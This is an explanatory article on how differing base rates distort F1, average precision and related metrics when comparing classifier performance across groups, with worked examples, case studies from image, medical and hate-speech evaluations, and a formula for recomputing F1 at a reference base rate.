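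The term "macro-F1" also has two meanings. Some researchers average the F1-scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall across classes and then take the harmonic mean of those two averages. Opitz cites a proof that the results can differ by as much as 0.5. In Group B they are 0.765 and 0.782. Opitz also examined 42 papers describing shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One team reported that it hadn't known the organizers used the other macro-F1 when it trained and validated its system. A gap between groups in multi-class F1 is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the formula and the share of every class in each group.

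### AUROC and average precision

The metrics so far describe a classifier at one threshold. AUROC and average precision summarise its performance across all thresholds, so the counts for Groups A and B are not enough to compute them.

AUROC does not depend on the base rate. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, and the base rate affects neither. It can also be computed by comparing the scores of one positive and one negative case at a time, so the number of cases in each class doesn't matter.

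Average precision is the sum, over all thresholds, of the precision at each threshold multiplied by the increase in recall from the next higher threshold. It approximates the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision at any given recall falls as positives become rarer, so the whole curve is lower. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, Williams (2020) drew the curve for a simple classifier on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, then used the precision formula to predict the curve for a test set with only 500 positives. The prediction closely matched the actual curve.

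Baygin and colleagues compare how AUROC and average precision respond to the base rate. They take the scores of 100 positive and 100 negative cases, then include each negative case 99 times, which lowers the base rate from 50% to 1% without changing the distribution of scores within either class. AUROC stays at 0.866, while average precision falls from 0.884 to 0.354. In a similar comparison, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) finds that average precision drops from 0.918 at a base rate of 50% to 0.463 at 5%.

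A ranking can be good even if its average precision is low. If the scores contain no information, precision at every threshold, and therefore average precision, is about equal to the base rate. The value of 0.354 is about 35 times this baseline, while 0.884 is less than twice its baseline of 0.5. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that whether a metric should reward common positives in this way depends on the context.

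AUROC, too, is invariant only if scores within each class have the same distribution in both groups, as they do under label shift. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that AUROC is exactly constant only if this condition holds perfectly, and that removing negative cases at random only approximates it. Two finite groups can therefore have slightly different AUROCs by chance. Of the 18 metrics in Li's simulations, which covered 156 data scenarios and five machine learning models, AUROC still varied least with the base rate. Li attributes this to AUROC's use of every threshold.

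### Do precision-recall-gain curves solve the problem?

Researchers disagree about one proposed replacement for average precision. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, rescale precision and recall so that they measure improvement over flagging everyone. That rule has a precision of π and a recall of 1. Any classifier whose precision or recall is below π has a lower F1 than the rule, so Flach and Kull place 0 at π and keep 1 as the maximum:

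Precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

Recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

The precision-recall-gain curve plots precision gain against recall gain, and the area under it summarises the classifier over many thresholds.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, want metrics that allow meaningful comparisons between groups with different base rates. They mainly use AUROC, but when positives are rare they switch to the area under the gain curve, which they call "properly normalized". Sutariya and Petersen (2025) include this area for the same purpose in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance across patient groups, and describe it as a remedy for base-rate dependence. Siblini and colleagues, however, state that the area still depends on the base rate.

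The algebra supports Siblini and colleagues. Williams substitutes the error rates into the two definitions and gets:

Precision gain = 1 − f/t

Recall gain = 1 − (π/(1 − π)) × (1 − t)/t

The base rate cancels out of precision gain, which is 0.875 in both groups, but not out of recall gain, which is 0.750 in Group A and 0.972 in Group B. This reverses the pattern for the ordinary metrics, where precision depends on the base rate and recall does not. Flach and Kull's rescaled F1 is the average of the two gains, which is 0.813 in Group A and 0.924 in Group B. Group B now has the higher score, although the error rates are still identical.

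The area under the curve also depends on the base rate, because the curve starts where recall gain is 0, which is where recall equals the base rate. The area covers only thresholds with a recall between 0.5 and 1 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, but those with a recall between 0.1 and 1 in a group with a base rate of 0.1.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the false positive rate at each threshold is the cube of recall, f = t³, in every group. AUROC is then 0.75 everywhere, and precision gain is 1 − t². Integrating precision gain over recall gain gives:

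Area = (π/(1 − π)) × ∫ (1 − t²)/t² dt, from t = π to 1, = 1 − π

The area is 0.5 for a group in which half the cases are positive and 0.9 for a group in which a tenth are positive, although the classifier ranks cases equally well in both.

Flach and Kull claimed only that the baselines are universal. This is correct, because flagging everyone gives a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 in any group. As Petersen and colleagues say, the curve puts this baseline in the same place for every group, but that does not imply that the areas under two groups' curves are comparable.

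The area is also hard to use when positives are extremely rare, according to Siblini and colleagues, because the gains cluster near 1. Sutariya and Petersen found that it can be undefined in small groups. If 10 of 1,000 people are sick, the curve should start at a recall of 0.01, the base rate, but finding a single sick person gives a recall of 0.1. Their toolbox therefore offers a partial area that starts further along the curve.

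### What invariant metrics leave out

AUROC does not reflect the threshold in use. A model that scores every sick person 0.51 and every healthy person 0.49 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but flags nobody if the threshold is 0.60. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) raises this concern about language systems, which usually have to make definite decisions. Finding a good threshold may be harder for some models than for others, so the model with the higher AUROC may not make the better decisions.

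Groups can have similar AUROCs but different specificities at the same threshold. Sutariya and Petersen tested a model that reads chest X-rays and predicts, among other labels, "No finding". This label was the positive class, so a false positive meant that the model had cleared a patient with a disease. With a single threshold for all patients, specificity differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC did not. The ROC curves were similar, but the shared threshold fell at a different point on each group's curve. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC would have missed the difference in how often the model overlooked disease.

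Metrics that do use the threshold, such as J and the false positive rate, do not show what share of the flagged people are healthy. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a detector that finds every positive case and has a false positive rate of 1%. If there are 100 negative cases for each positive one, half of its detections are false alarms.

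The effect of the base rate on precision matters most when a flag has serious consequences. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines tools that predict rare violence and can influence decisions about preventive detention. With an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of "high-risk" flags are correct if half the people assessed go on to commit violence. That share falls to about 25% at a base rate of 10%, and to about 10% at a base rate of 3%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that one ROC curve can correspond to very different precision-recall curves as the class ratio changes, and recommends always reporting that ratio for the test set.

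*Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* treats invariance to the base rate as a weakness. A doctor who sees a test result needs to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on how common the disease is. The paper therefore proposes an index that uses precision and negative predictive value instead of recall and specificity. Adding the two predictive values and subtracting 1 gives 0.707 for Group A and 0.446 for Group B. Since J is 0.70 in both groups, that difference comes entirely from the base rates.

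## How much has the base rate distorted real subgroup evaluations?

In some published evaluations, differences in base rates have created, hidden or reversed gaps between groups. In others, they could explain only a small part of the gap, and some gaps remain even when every group has the same base rate. Much of the evidence concerns average precision or accuracy instead of F1, but these metrics also depend on the base rate.

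### Average precision in image recognition

A model that looks for many objects in a photograph performs a separate yes-or-no task for each one. For the label "necktie", the positive cases are the images that contain a necktie, so the base rate is higher for men than for women if neckties appear more often in images of men. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* that such differences mostly reflect how the dataset was assembled, and argue that comparisons between groups should therefore not depend on them.

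In their first case study, Hall and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text and can recognise objects it was not specifically trained to find, on two large collections of labelled photographs, Visual Genome and MS-COCO. Neither collection records people's gender, so they inferred it from words that annotators had used, such as "husband" or "girl", and left out images that fitted both groups. They kept objects that appeared in at least 50 images per group, which gave 364 objects in Visual Genome and 72 in MS-COCO.

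They first computed average precision without resampling the images. Then they drew new samples with one positive image for every five negative ones, for each object in each group, which set all base rates to 1/6. They repeated the sampling 250 times to obtain intervals for the gaps between the groups.

CLIP at first seemed better at recognising umbrellas, dresses and hair in images of women. With a fixed ratio, these gaps shrank or disappeared. For earrings and helmets, the gap reversed.

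The correction also changed the result averaged over all objects. In both collections, the original evaluation found no significant difference between the groups, but the corrected one found that CLIP performed better on images of men. High base rates had probably raised the scores for images of women on some objects enough to offset lower performance on others.

The corrected evaluation also changed the groups, so the ratio may not be the only cause. In Visual Genome, Hall and colleagues stopped assigning a gender based on people who filled only a small part of the picture. They also dropped words such as "mother", which annotators often used for animals. MS-COCO gives clearer evidence about the ratio, because its groups came from captions, so the size rule did not apply, and dropping the words made little difference.

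Recall and the false positive rate changed much less than average precision when the ratio was fixed, as the algebra predicts. They were more sensitive to the definition of the groups. Hall and colleagues suspect the thresholds caused this, since they chose a new one for each object whenever the set of images changed.

The second case study compared two models, ViT and TResNet, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of people and everyday objects from around the world. The groups were Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, and the corrected samples had one positive image for every four negatives. The correction reduced the gaps between continents for many objects with both models. For bookcases, it changed which model had the larger gap, so an evaluator choosing the model with the smaller gap could have picked a different one.

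The groups' images can still differ in other ways after the ratio is fixed. For example, suits and ties may appear together more often in images of men, which can make some negative images harder to classify in that group. Many large gaps remained after the correction, and Hall and colleagues traced some to labels that covered different things in different groups. About 30% of the "shower" photographs from Asia showed a bucket or basin, compared with fewer than 5% of those from Europe.

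### Accuracy on skin lesions

Sutariya and Petersen trained a neural network to detect malignant skin lesions in ISIC2020, a public collection of photographs. They compared its performance across patient groups, including groups defined by the lesion's location on the body, using the 20% of images they had kept for testing. Accuracy differed significantly between groups, but AUROC did not. They concluded that the differences in accuracy were "apparently primarily a function" of the groups' base rates.

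The formula for accuracy allows a rough check of this explanation. If two groups have the same recall and specificity, their accuracy gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference between recall and specificity. For Groups A and B, that is 0.40 × 0.10, or 0.04. Base rates can therefore produce a large accuracy gap on their own only if they differ a lot and the classifier is much better at recognising one class than the other.

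Base rates can also matter because a model may give generally higher scores to groups in which cancer is more common. With one threshold for everyone, it would then wrongly flag more healthy patients in those groups. Similar AUROCs do not rule this out, as the chest X-ray example showed. Recall and specificity for each group would show whether this happened with the skin lesions.

The AUROC result also needs some caution. A difference that is not significant may still exist, especially in small groups with few malignant lesions.

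### F1 in hate-speech detection

Class counts from a recent evaluation of hate-speech detectors allow an estimate of the base rate's effect on F1 itself. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) retested detectors on HateBench, a set of texts about 34 identity groups, written by language models and labelled by people as hateful or not. They compared F1 across the models that wrote the texts and concluded that detectors still do worse on text from newer models, such as GPT-4, than on text from older ones, such as GPT-3.5.

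The groups here are sources of text rather than people, but the problem is the same. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 30% of the GPT-4 texts. Perspective, Google's detector, had an overall recall of 0.873 and a precision of 0.770, which together imply a false positive rate of about 0.226. Putting this recall and false positive rate into the F1 formula, along with each model's share of hateful texts, gives the score Perspective would have had on that model's texts if its error rates had been the same for every model.

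| Model that wrote the texts | Share hateful | Actual F1 | F1 with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.933 | 0.890 |
| Vicuna | 0.62 | 0.919 | 0.867 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.45 | 0.709 | 0.813 |
| Dolly2 | 0.36 | 0.754 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4 | 0.30 | 0.613 | 0.728 |
| OPT | 0.27 | 0.593 | 0.706 |

The actual F1 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 0.32. With equal error rates it would still be 0.16, so base rates alone could produce about half of it. The same calculation for TweetHate, the detector with the highest overall F1, gives 0.09 out of a gap of 0.16. These are estimates, because they depend on which error rates one holds fixed. But they suggest that the detors do make more errors on GPT-4's texts, and that F1 makes the difference look about twice as large.

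Becker and colleagues also generated a new set of texts, in which GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful examples. When a group has no hateful examples, F1 is 0 if the detector flags even one text and undefined if it flags none. F1 therefore cannot show whether a detector works better on one of these models' texts than on another's.

Base rates matter much less in another part of the same evaluation. Becker and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, label the original texts and compared its labels with the human ones. F1 was lowest for texts about Asian people (0.754) and Black people (0.761), and highest for texts about Christians (0.959) and Mormons (0.955).

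Overall, GPT-5-mini had a recall of 0.918 and wrongly labelled 748 of 4,197 non-hateful texts as hateful, a false positive rate of 0.178. The share of hateful texts ranged from about 38% to 53% across identity groups in the new dataset, and Becker and colleagues describe this distribution as consistent with the original dataset's. If every group had these overall error rates, F1 would be 0.831 at a base rate of 38% and 0.884 at 53%. That difference of 0.05 is only about a quarter of the actual range in F1 across groups.

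The extreme scores are also hard to explain without unequal error rates. If GPT-5-mini had its overall error rates on texts about Asian people, an F1 of 0.754 would mean that only about 26% of those texts were hateful. The F1 for texts about Christians is slightly higher than GPT-5-mini could reach at those error rates even if every text were hateful. GPT-5-mini therefore agreed with the human labels more often for some groups than for others, although the labels may be less reliable for certain groups.

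In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that the group targeted by a post affected a language model's hate-speech detection more than the political persona they gave the model. The base rate stays the same across personas because the posts are the same. But each target group has different posts, so some of the difference in F1 between groups may come from the share of posts that are hateful.

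Reporting error rates avoids this ambiguity. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a written moderation policy and counted how often it mistook non-hateful posts for hate speech. It misclassified 9 of the 11 non-hateful posts that mentioned Jewish people, but only 4 of the 29 that mentioned women. Eleven posts are too few for a precise estimate.

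Badhe and Tiwari then added rules that another model had learned from examples. On a second dataset, the rules raised macro-F1 for all posts from 0.695 to 0.737. But among 27 posts that mentioned the tracked groups and were not hate speech, the number wrongly labelled as hate speech rose from 2 to 5. The rise may be due to chance, but it shows that overall F1 can improve while errors affecting particular groups increase.

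### A gap that changes direction

F1 gaps can also change direction between classes of the same test. Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge from video images how engaged students were, in *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model*. Annotators had rated the students on four levels, and the most common rating was "high" for men and "very high" for women.

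| Class treated as positive | F1 for men | F1 for women |
|---|---|---|
| High engagement | 0.680 | 0.462 |
| Very high engagement | 0.277 | 0.500 |

Each gender had the higher F1 for the rating that was most common in its own group, as one would expect from base rates. But the model also predicted "very high" for 43% of the women's images and 23% of the men's, which could produce the same pattern by changing recall.

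Thiering and colleagues controlled for the difference in labels by drawing test samples of 168 images with equal numbers for every combination of gender and engagement level. They repeated this ten times. The model still tended to rate men as less engaged, so the difference in labels did not fully explain its behaviour. They did not report F1 for these samples, so the size of the base rate's contribution is unknown.

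They then retrained the model to rely less on gender-related features. On the original test data, the F1 gap for "very high" engagement narrowed from 0.22 to 0.08, mainly because the women's score fell from 0.50 to 0.37. Thiering and colleagues consider this drop understandable, since the women's labels were skewed towards high engagement and the new model followed that skew less closely. They could not tell whether the women really were more engaged or annotators had judged them differently.

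### When the model changes with the base rate

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) report some of the most dramatic F1 figures, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of the base rate. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, they used UCI Adult, a dataset of census records, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They drew subsets of 1,100 people with different shares of high earners, trained models on two-thirds of each subset and tested them on the rest, repeating the split 50 times.

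For a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, average F1 rose from 0.042 when 1% of people were high earners to 0.830 at 50% and 0.977 at 95%. But each score comes from newly trained models, whose error rates also changed.

The table shows how much the base rate has distorted F1. Brzezinski and colleagues report recall and AUC. Their AUC values appear to come from yes-or-no predictions, which would make them equal to balanced accuracy and allow the false positive rates to be calculated from the two figures. The last two columns show what F1 would be if the error rates had stayed at their values for a base rate of 0.50, and the F1 from flagging everyone.

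| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Actual F1 | F1 with fixed error rates | F1 for flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.089 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.493 | 0.182 |
| 0.50 | 0.831 | 0.171 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.618 | 0.958 | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.747 | 0.977 | 0.903 | 0.974 |

When there were few high earners to learn from, the forest rarely predicted a high income and missed nearly all the high earners. When almost everyone was a high earner, it predicted a high income for nearly everyone, including about three-quarters of the people who earned less. Its high F1 here, 0.977, was only 0.003 above the score for predicting a high income for everyone.

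The experiment does not give a single figure for the effect of the base rate, because the result depends heavily on which forest's error rates are held fixed. With the error rates of the forest trained on balanced data, F1 would still have ranged from 0.089 to 0.903, which might suggest that the base rate explains most of the change. With the error rates of the forest trained on data with 1% high earners, F1 would be only about 0.06 even at a base rate of 50%, because that model misses nearly all positive cases.

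These scores also do not compare groups of people, because they cover everyone in the test data. Brzezinski and colleagues gave women and men the same share of high earners in each subset. They compared the sexes using other measures, including the difference in recall, which became unstable when there were few positive cases. At a base rate of 1%, each test set contained about four high earners, two of each sex, so missing one person could change a group's recall from 1 to 0.5.

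### Tests with equal base rates

Some evaluations avoid the problem by giving every group the same share of positive cases. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested programs that try to tell AI-generated text from human writing. The researchers collected human texts from 41 groups, defined by characteristics such as race, age, dialect and topic, and asked language models to write a new version of each text. The final dataset has 208,166 pairs. Half the texts in every group are AI-generated, so F1 gaps between groups cannot come from differences in base rates.

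The results are hard to interpret, however, because it is unclear which class is positive. Basu and colleagues say that their main results use only human-written texts, and they describe precision as a sign of how reliably a detector identifies AI text. On only human texts, any detector that made at least one positive prediction would have a precision of 1 if human text were the positive class, or 0 if AI text were. Most of the reported values lie between 0 and 1.

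Nearly all the figures fit together if each score uses both halves of the data, with human text as the positive class in the main results and AI text in the appendix. The main exceptions are the results of one detector, Radar, for dialect and formality. Read this way, the results for two other detectors look like this:

| Detector and group | Human texts labelled human | AI texts labelled AI | F1 with human text positive | F1 with AI text positive |
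|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZipPy, bloggers in their 30s | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| ZipPy, African American Vernacular English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| ZipPy, essays by female students | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Desklib, essays by English learners | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Desklib, essays by other students | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

ZipPy judges texts by how well they compress alongside a sample of AI writing. It labelled almost every blog and dialect text as human. Its F1 for these texts was about 0.66, higher than for student essays, and Basu and colleagues present this as better performance. With human text as the positive class, labelling every text as human would give an F1 of 0.667 when half of the texts are human. With AI text as the positive class, ZipPy's predictions for blogs and dialects give an F1 close to 0. So even when equal base rates make groups comparable,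 a high F1 is not meaningful on its own.

Desklib, a neural network, labelled 23% of human-written essays by English learners as AI-generated, compared with 15% of those by other students. It recognised 99% of the AI versions in both groups. The F1 gap of 0.06, with human text as the positive class, therefore comes from more frequent false accusations against English learners.

Changing only the name of a group in otherwise identical sentences gives even closer control. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applies this method to language models that detect hate speech, using sentence templates from the HateCheck test suite. Every group appears in the same hateful and harmless sentences, so the base rate and wording match. For most combinations of model and group, any excess of missed hate speech was small enough to be due to chance. Women were an exception. One model, Hy4 Preview,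 missed 32 hateful statements about women but flagged the same sentences when they named any other protected group.

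## How can F1 be recomputed at a common base rate?

Few test sets have the same share of positives in every group. An evaluator can correct for this by keeping each group's measured recall and false positive rate and calculating the F1 the group would have at one shared base rate. Siblini and colleagues call this shared rate π0 and the score "calibrated F1". The name is unrelated to calibrated risk scores, which match observed frequencies, so "F1 at a reference base rate" is clearer.

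### Rescaling the false positives

A group with base rate π has (1 − π)/π negatives per positive. At the reference base rate it would have (1 − π0)/π0. Dividing the second number by the first gives the factor by which negatives become more or less common relative to positives:

w = π(1 − π0) / (π0(1 − π))

If the error rates stay fixed, the number of false positives per true positive changes by the same factor. The evaluator therefore multiplies the false positives by w, leaves the other counts alone, and computes precision and F1 as usual:

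Precision at π0 = TP / (TP + w × FP)

F1 at π0 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

The group's own base rate then cancels out. The ratio FP/TP equals f(1 − π)/(tπ), and multiplying it by w leaves f(1 − π0)/(tπ0), which does not contain π. The result is the formula for F1 with π0 in place of π:

F1 at π0 = 2t / (1 + t + f(1 − π0)/π0)

For Group B at a reference base rate of 0.5, w is (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.9), or 1/9. Its 90 false positives count as 10, and F1 is 160 / (160 + 10 + 20), or 0.842, the same as Group A's.

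| Reference base rate | Group A's false positives (50) count as | Group B's false positives (90) count as | F1 in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 0.842 |
| 0.3 | 116.7 | 23.3 | 0.787 |
| 0.1 | 450 | 90 | 0.593 |

The original gap of 0.25 disappears in every row, as it should for two groups with identical error rates. The shared score still depends on the reference base rate, so it is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states that rate.

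*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* gives an equivalent correction that weights each true positive by π0/π and each false positive by (1 − π0)/(1 − π). For Group B at π0 = 0.5, these weights are 5 and 0.556, which turn 80 true positives and 90 false positives into 400 and 50, the same as Group A's counts. The paper uses the weights to adjust precision, then combines adjusted precision with recall. An evaluator who puts the weighted counts straight into the F1 formula must also multiply the false negatives by 5, because leaving them at 20 would give Group B an F1 of 0.920 instead of 0.842.

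A reader can also correct published results without the counts. The number of false positives per true positive is (1 − precision)/precision, which is 1.125 for Group B. Multiplying by w gives 0.125, so precision at π0 = 0.5 is 1/(1 + 0.125), or 0.889. If a paper reports F1 and recall t but not precision, precision equals F1 × t / (2t − F1). The reader needs the group's base rate, its recall, and either its precision or its F1. F1 alone is not enough, because many pairs of error rates produce the same score.

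The correction also works for other metrics built on precision. For average precision, the evaluator corrects precision at every threshold. Recall gain was 0.750 in Group A and 0.972 in Group B, but it becomes 0.750 in both if the evaluator replaces π with π0 = 0.5 in the definition of recall gain.

### Tests of the correction

Siblini and colleagues first tried the correction on artificial data. They drew one measurement per case from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives. The two curves overlap so much that even the best possible classifier has an AUROC of only about 0.56. They generated a million cases at each of several base rates between 0.5 and 0.001, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Ordinary F1 and average precision changed greatly with the base rate, while the corrected versions, with π0 = 0.5, barely changed.

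A useful metric also has to fall when a classifier gets worse. Another experiment moved the two curves closer together, which made the classes harder to separate, and used a new random base rate for each run. The corrected metrics declined smoothly. The ordinary ones also declined, but they jumped up and down with the base rate.

Both experiments drew positives from one distribution and negatives from another, and kept both distributions the same at every base rate, so the error rates at any given threshold could change only by chance. The experiments confirm that the arithmetic works when the distributions stay the same, which may not be true of real groups.

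Before this correction existed, *Facing Imbalanced Data* (Jeni, Cohn and De la Torre, 2013) recommended reporting scores normalised for class imbalance alongside the original ones. Siblini and colleagues describe its method as repeated undersampling, which means discarding cases at random until the test set has the desired base rate, computing the metric, and averaging over many draws. They compared this with their formula on a public set of real card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. For several values of π0, the average precision from the formula was very close to the mean of 1,000 random draws. The formula needs no simulation and gives the same answer every time.

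### What resampling, reweighting and balanced test sets cost

Undersampling throws away data. To bring Group B to a base rate of 0.5, an evaluator has to keep all 100 sick people and discard 800 of the 900 healthy ones. On average, 10 of the 100 remaining healthy people will be false positives, but a typical draw contains from 7 to 13, which puts F1 between 0.83 and 0.86. The formula uses data from all 1,000 people and gives 0.842.

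*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* shows how large this noise can be. The researchers used an image classifier to find agamas, a kind of lizard, in the ImageNet validation set, where one image in 1,000 shows one. They wanted the precision-recall curve for a base rate of 1%. Adjusting the full-set results by formula gave a single curve. They also discarded negatives until 5,000 images remained, repeated this 30 times, and got curves that differed considerably. The researchers therefore recommend keeping every test case and adjusting the metric.

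Resampling with replacement avoids shrinking the test set, because the same case can appear more than once. Hall and colleagues used it to fix the ratio of positives to negatives in each group. In their first study, they chose a one-to-five ratio because it kept all the objects and left a reasonable number of images for each. Resampling cannot make up for a shortage of images, though, because repeating a few images adds no information about how the model handles others.

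Repeating cases can also make results look more certain than they are. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, resampled X-rays to balance racial groups on size, age and disease prevalence. In the CheXpert dataset, recall for the label "no finding" among Black patients was 0.84 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.88) in the original test set and 0.81 (0.80 to 0.82) after resampling. The second interval was a quarter as wide, although the resampled set contained no new patients. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating the interval from repeated draws of the original patients, with the balancing step redone for each draw.

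Resampling has an advantage over a formula that uses only the base rate because it can also balance other characteristics. In the same data, the false positive rate for "no finding" was 0.23 for Black patients and 0.20 for white patients before resampling, and 0.20 for both afterwards. Changing the share of positives at random leaves the false positive rate the same on average, so the change probably came from balancing age, as Black patients in the test set were on average seven years younger than white patients. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the gap in recall stayed at 0.06, and Glocker and colleagues concluded that the model was worse at detecting this condition in Black patients.

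Reweighting can also balance several characteristics, without repeating or discarding anyone. Pfohl and colleagues weight the cases of the whole test population until a chosen variable has the same distribution as in one group, then compare the group's actual performance with the weighted population's. If the variable is the true class, the weighted population has the group's base rate. Weighting Groups A and B together to Group B's base rate of 0.1 gives an F1 of 0.593, the same as Group B's own score.

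This comparison keeps each group at its actual base rate, so the evaluator does not need to choose π0. But it compares each group with the population instead of with the other groups. Pfohl and colleagues developed it for metrics that average a value over individual cases. F1 is not such an average, so the evaluator has to calculate it from the weighted counts.

The evaluator can instead build equal base rates into the test set. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* describes validation and test sets of chest X-rays with equal numbers of normal and abnormal images and equal shares of each patient group. The researchers used the remaining normal images to build training sets in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A fixed, balanced test set suited this experiment because only the training data changed.

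The smallest combination of group and class limits the size of a balanced set. Group B has only 100 sick people, so a balanced set drawn from Groups A and B can include at most 100 sick and 100 healthy people from each group, or 400 of the 2,000 available. The balanced set's F1 of 0.842 would also be unrealistic for Group B, because a hospital would see 0.593 at the group's actual base rate.

*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* warns about this kind of optimism and says that a test set should resemble the real class distribution as closely as possible. It acknowledges that this is often impractical. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, researchers would need about 10,000 labelled healthy people for every sick one. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, which appeared just over a year later and shares two authors with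 the first paper, argues instead that a test set should contain enough cases of each class to measure both error rates precisely. The evaluator can then calculate precision for any base rate. This is the better plan for comparing groups, since one test set works for many base rates.

### When the correction magnifies noise

The formula uses all the data, but its result can still be imprecise when a group has little data. If the reference base rate is much lower than the group's own, w is large, so a small error in the false positive rate causes a large error in F1.

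Suppose a test set contains only 50 healthy people from some group, and the classifier flags none of them. If its recall is 0.80, the recomputed F1 is 0.889 at every reference base rate, because scaling zero false positives still gives zero. But a classifier with an actual false positive rate of 5% would also flag none of the 50 about 8% of the time. With the same recall, its F1 at π0 = 0.01 would be 0.237.

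*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* gives a bound for this uncertainty. Suppose recall is 0.6 and the false positive rate is 0.001, and each could be off by 10% of its value. The range of possible precision is then at most 0.10 wide, whatever the base rate. If the false positive rate could be off by 50% instead, the range can be as wide as 0.31. Even 10,000 negative cases may be too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, because at a rate of 0.001 they produce only about ten false positives.

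Jørgensen and Hansen simulated the corrected F1 with 10,000 cases at different base rates and found that it varied widely when there were fewer than about 40 positives. The correction removes the systematic effect of the base rate, but recall estimates are still less precise when positives are rare. If a group has no positives, recall is undefined, so the corrected F1 cannot be calculated.

### Choosing the reference base rate

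The choice of π0 can determine which group has the higher F1 if their error rates differ. Groups with identical error rates always share the same F1, although its value depends on π0. Suppose Group C has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.20, while Group D has a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The classifier finds a larger share of the sick people in Group C, but it also flags a larger share of the healthy ones.

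| Reference base rate | F1 in Group C | F1 in Group D | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.800 | C |
| 0.4 | 0.818 | 0.789 | C |
| 0.3 | 0.761 | 0.771 | D |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.737 | D |
| 0.1 | 0.486 | 0.651 | D |

The order changes at a base rate of about 0.32. Setting the two groups' formulas equal shows where this happens in general. With subscripts for the groups, the number of negatives per positive at the crossing point is:

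(1 − π0)/π0 = (t₁ − t₂) / (t₂f₁ − t₁f₂)

For Groups C and D, this is 0.20 / 0.095, or 2.1. The equation has at most one solution, so as the reference base rate changes, the F1 ranking of two groups can reverse at most once. It reverses only if the group with the higher recall also has the higher ratio of false positive rate to recall. Otherwise the same group has the higher F1 at every reference base rate, and the choice of π0 affects only the size of the gap.

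The false positive rate has only a ninth as much weight at a reference base rate of 0.5 as at 0.1, so 0.5 is not a neutral choice. A high π0 therefore favours groups with high recall, while a low π0 favours groups with few false positives per true positive.

Siblini and colleagues tested how much the choice of metric affects model rankings in practice. For each of about 600 public datasets, they chose 30 models at random, ranked them by different metrics, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The choice of metric made fairly little difference on the datasets with a base rate above 0.2, which were over 90% of the total. Even the two metrics with the least similar rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81.

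In the four datasets with a base rate below 0.01, many of the metrics often disagreed about which model was best. With π0 = 0.5, the corrected metrics agreed more with AUROC than with their uncorrected versions. With π0 at ten times the true base rate, still far below 0.5, they stayed much closer to the uncorrected versions. Siblini and colleagues therefore advise against an arbitrary π0 and recommend a value close to the true base rate, unless the evaluator is specifically interested in a different one. Four datasets are too few to show how often the best model would change, but it can change because the weights depend on π0.

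To compare patient groups, Siblini and colleagues suggest using the average base rate across the groups. For Groups A and B this is 0.3, which gives both an F1 of 0.787. This average can differ from the base rate of the whole test set. If Group B had nine times as many people as Group A, 14% of the people tested would be sick, and F1 at that rate would be 0.663. To evaluate a model before deployment, they suggest using the lowest base rate the developer expects, since this shows the worst case.

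Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the reference base rate π0 to their task instead. They used the corrected F1 to match Stack Exchange tags to features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a language model's internal activity. They judged each setting of π0 by whether strengthening a matched feature made the model write about the tagged topic. A value of 0.5 worked badly, and they settled on 0.001.

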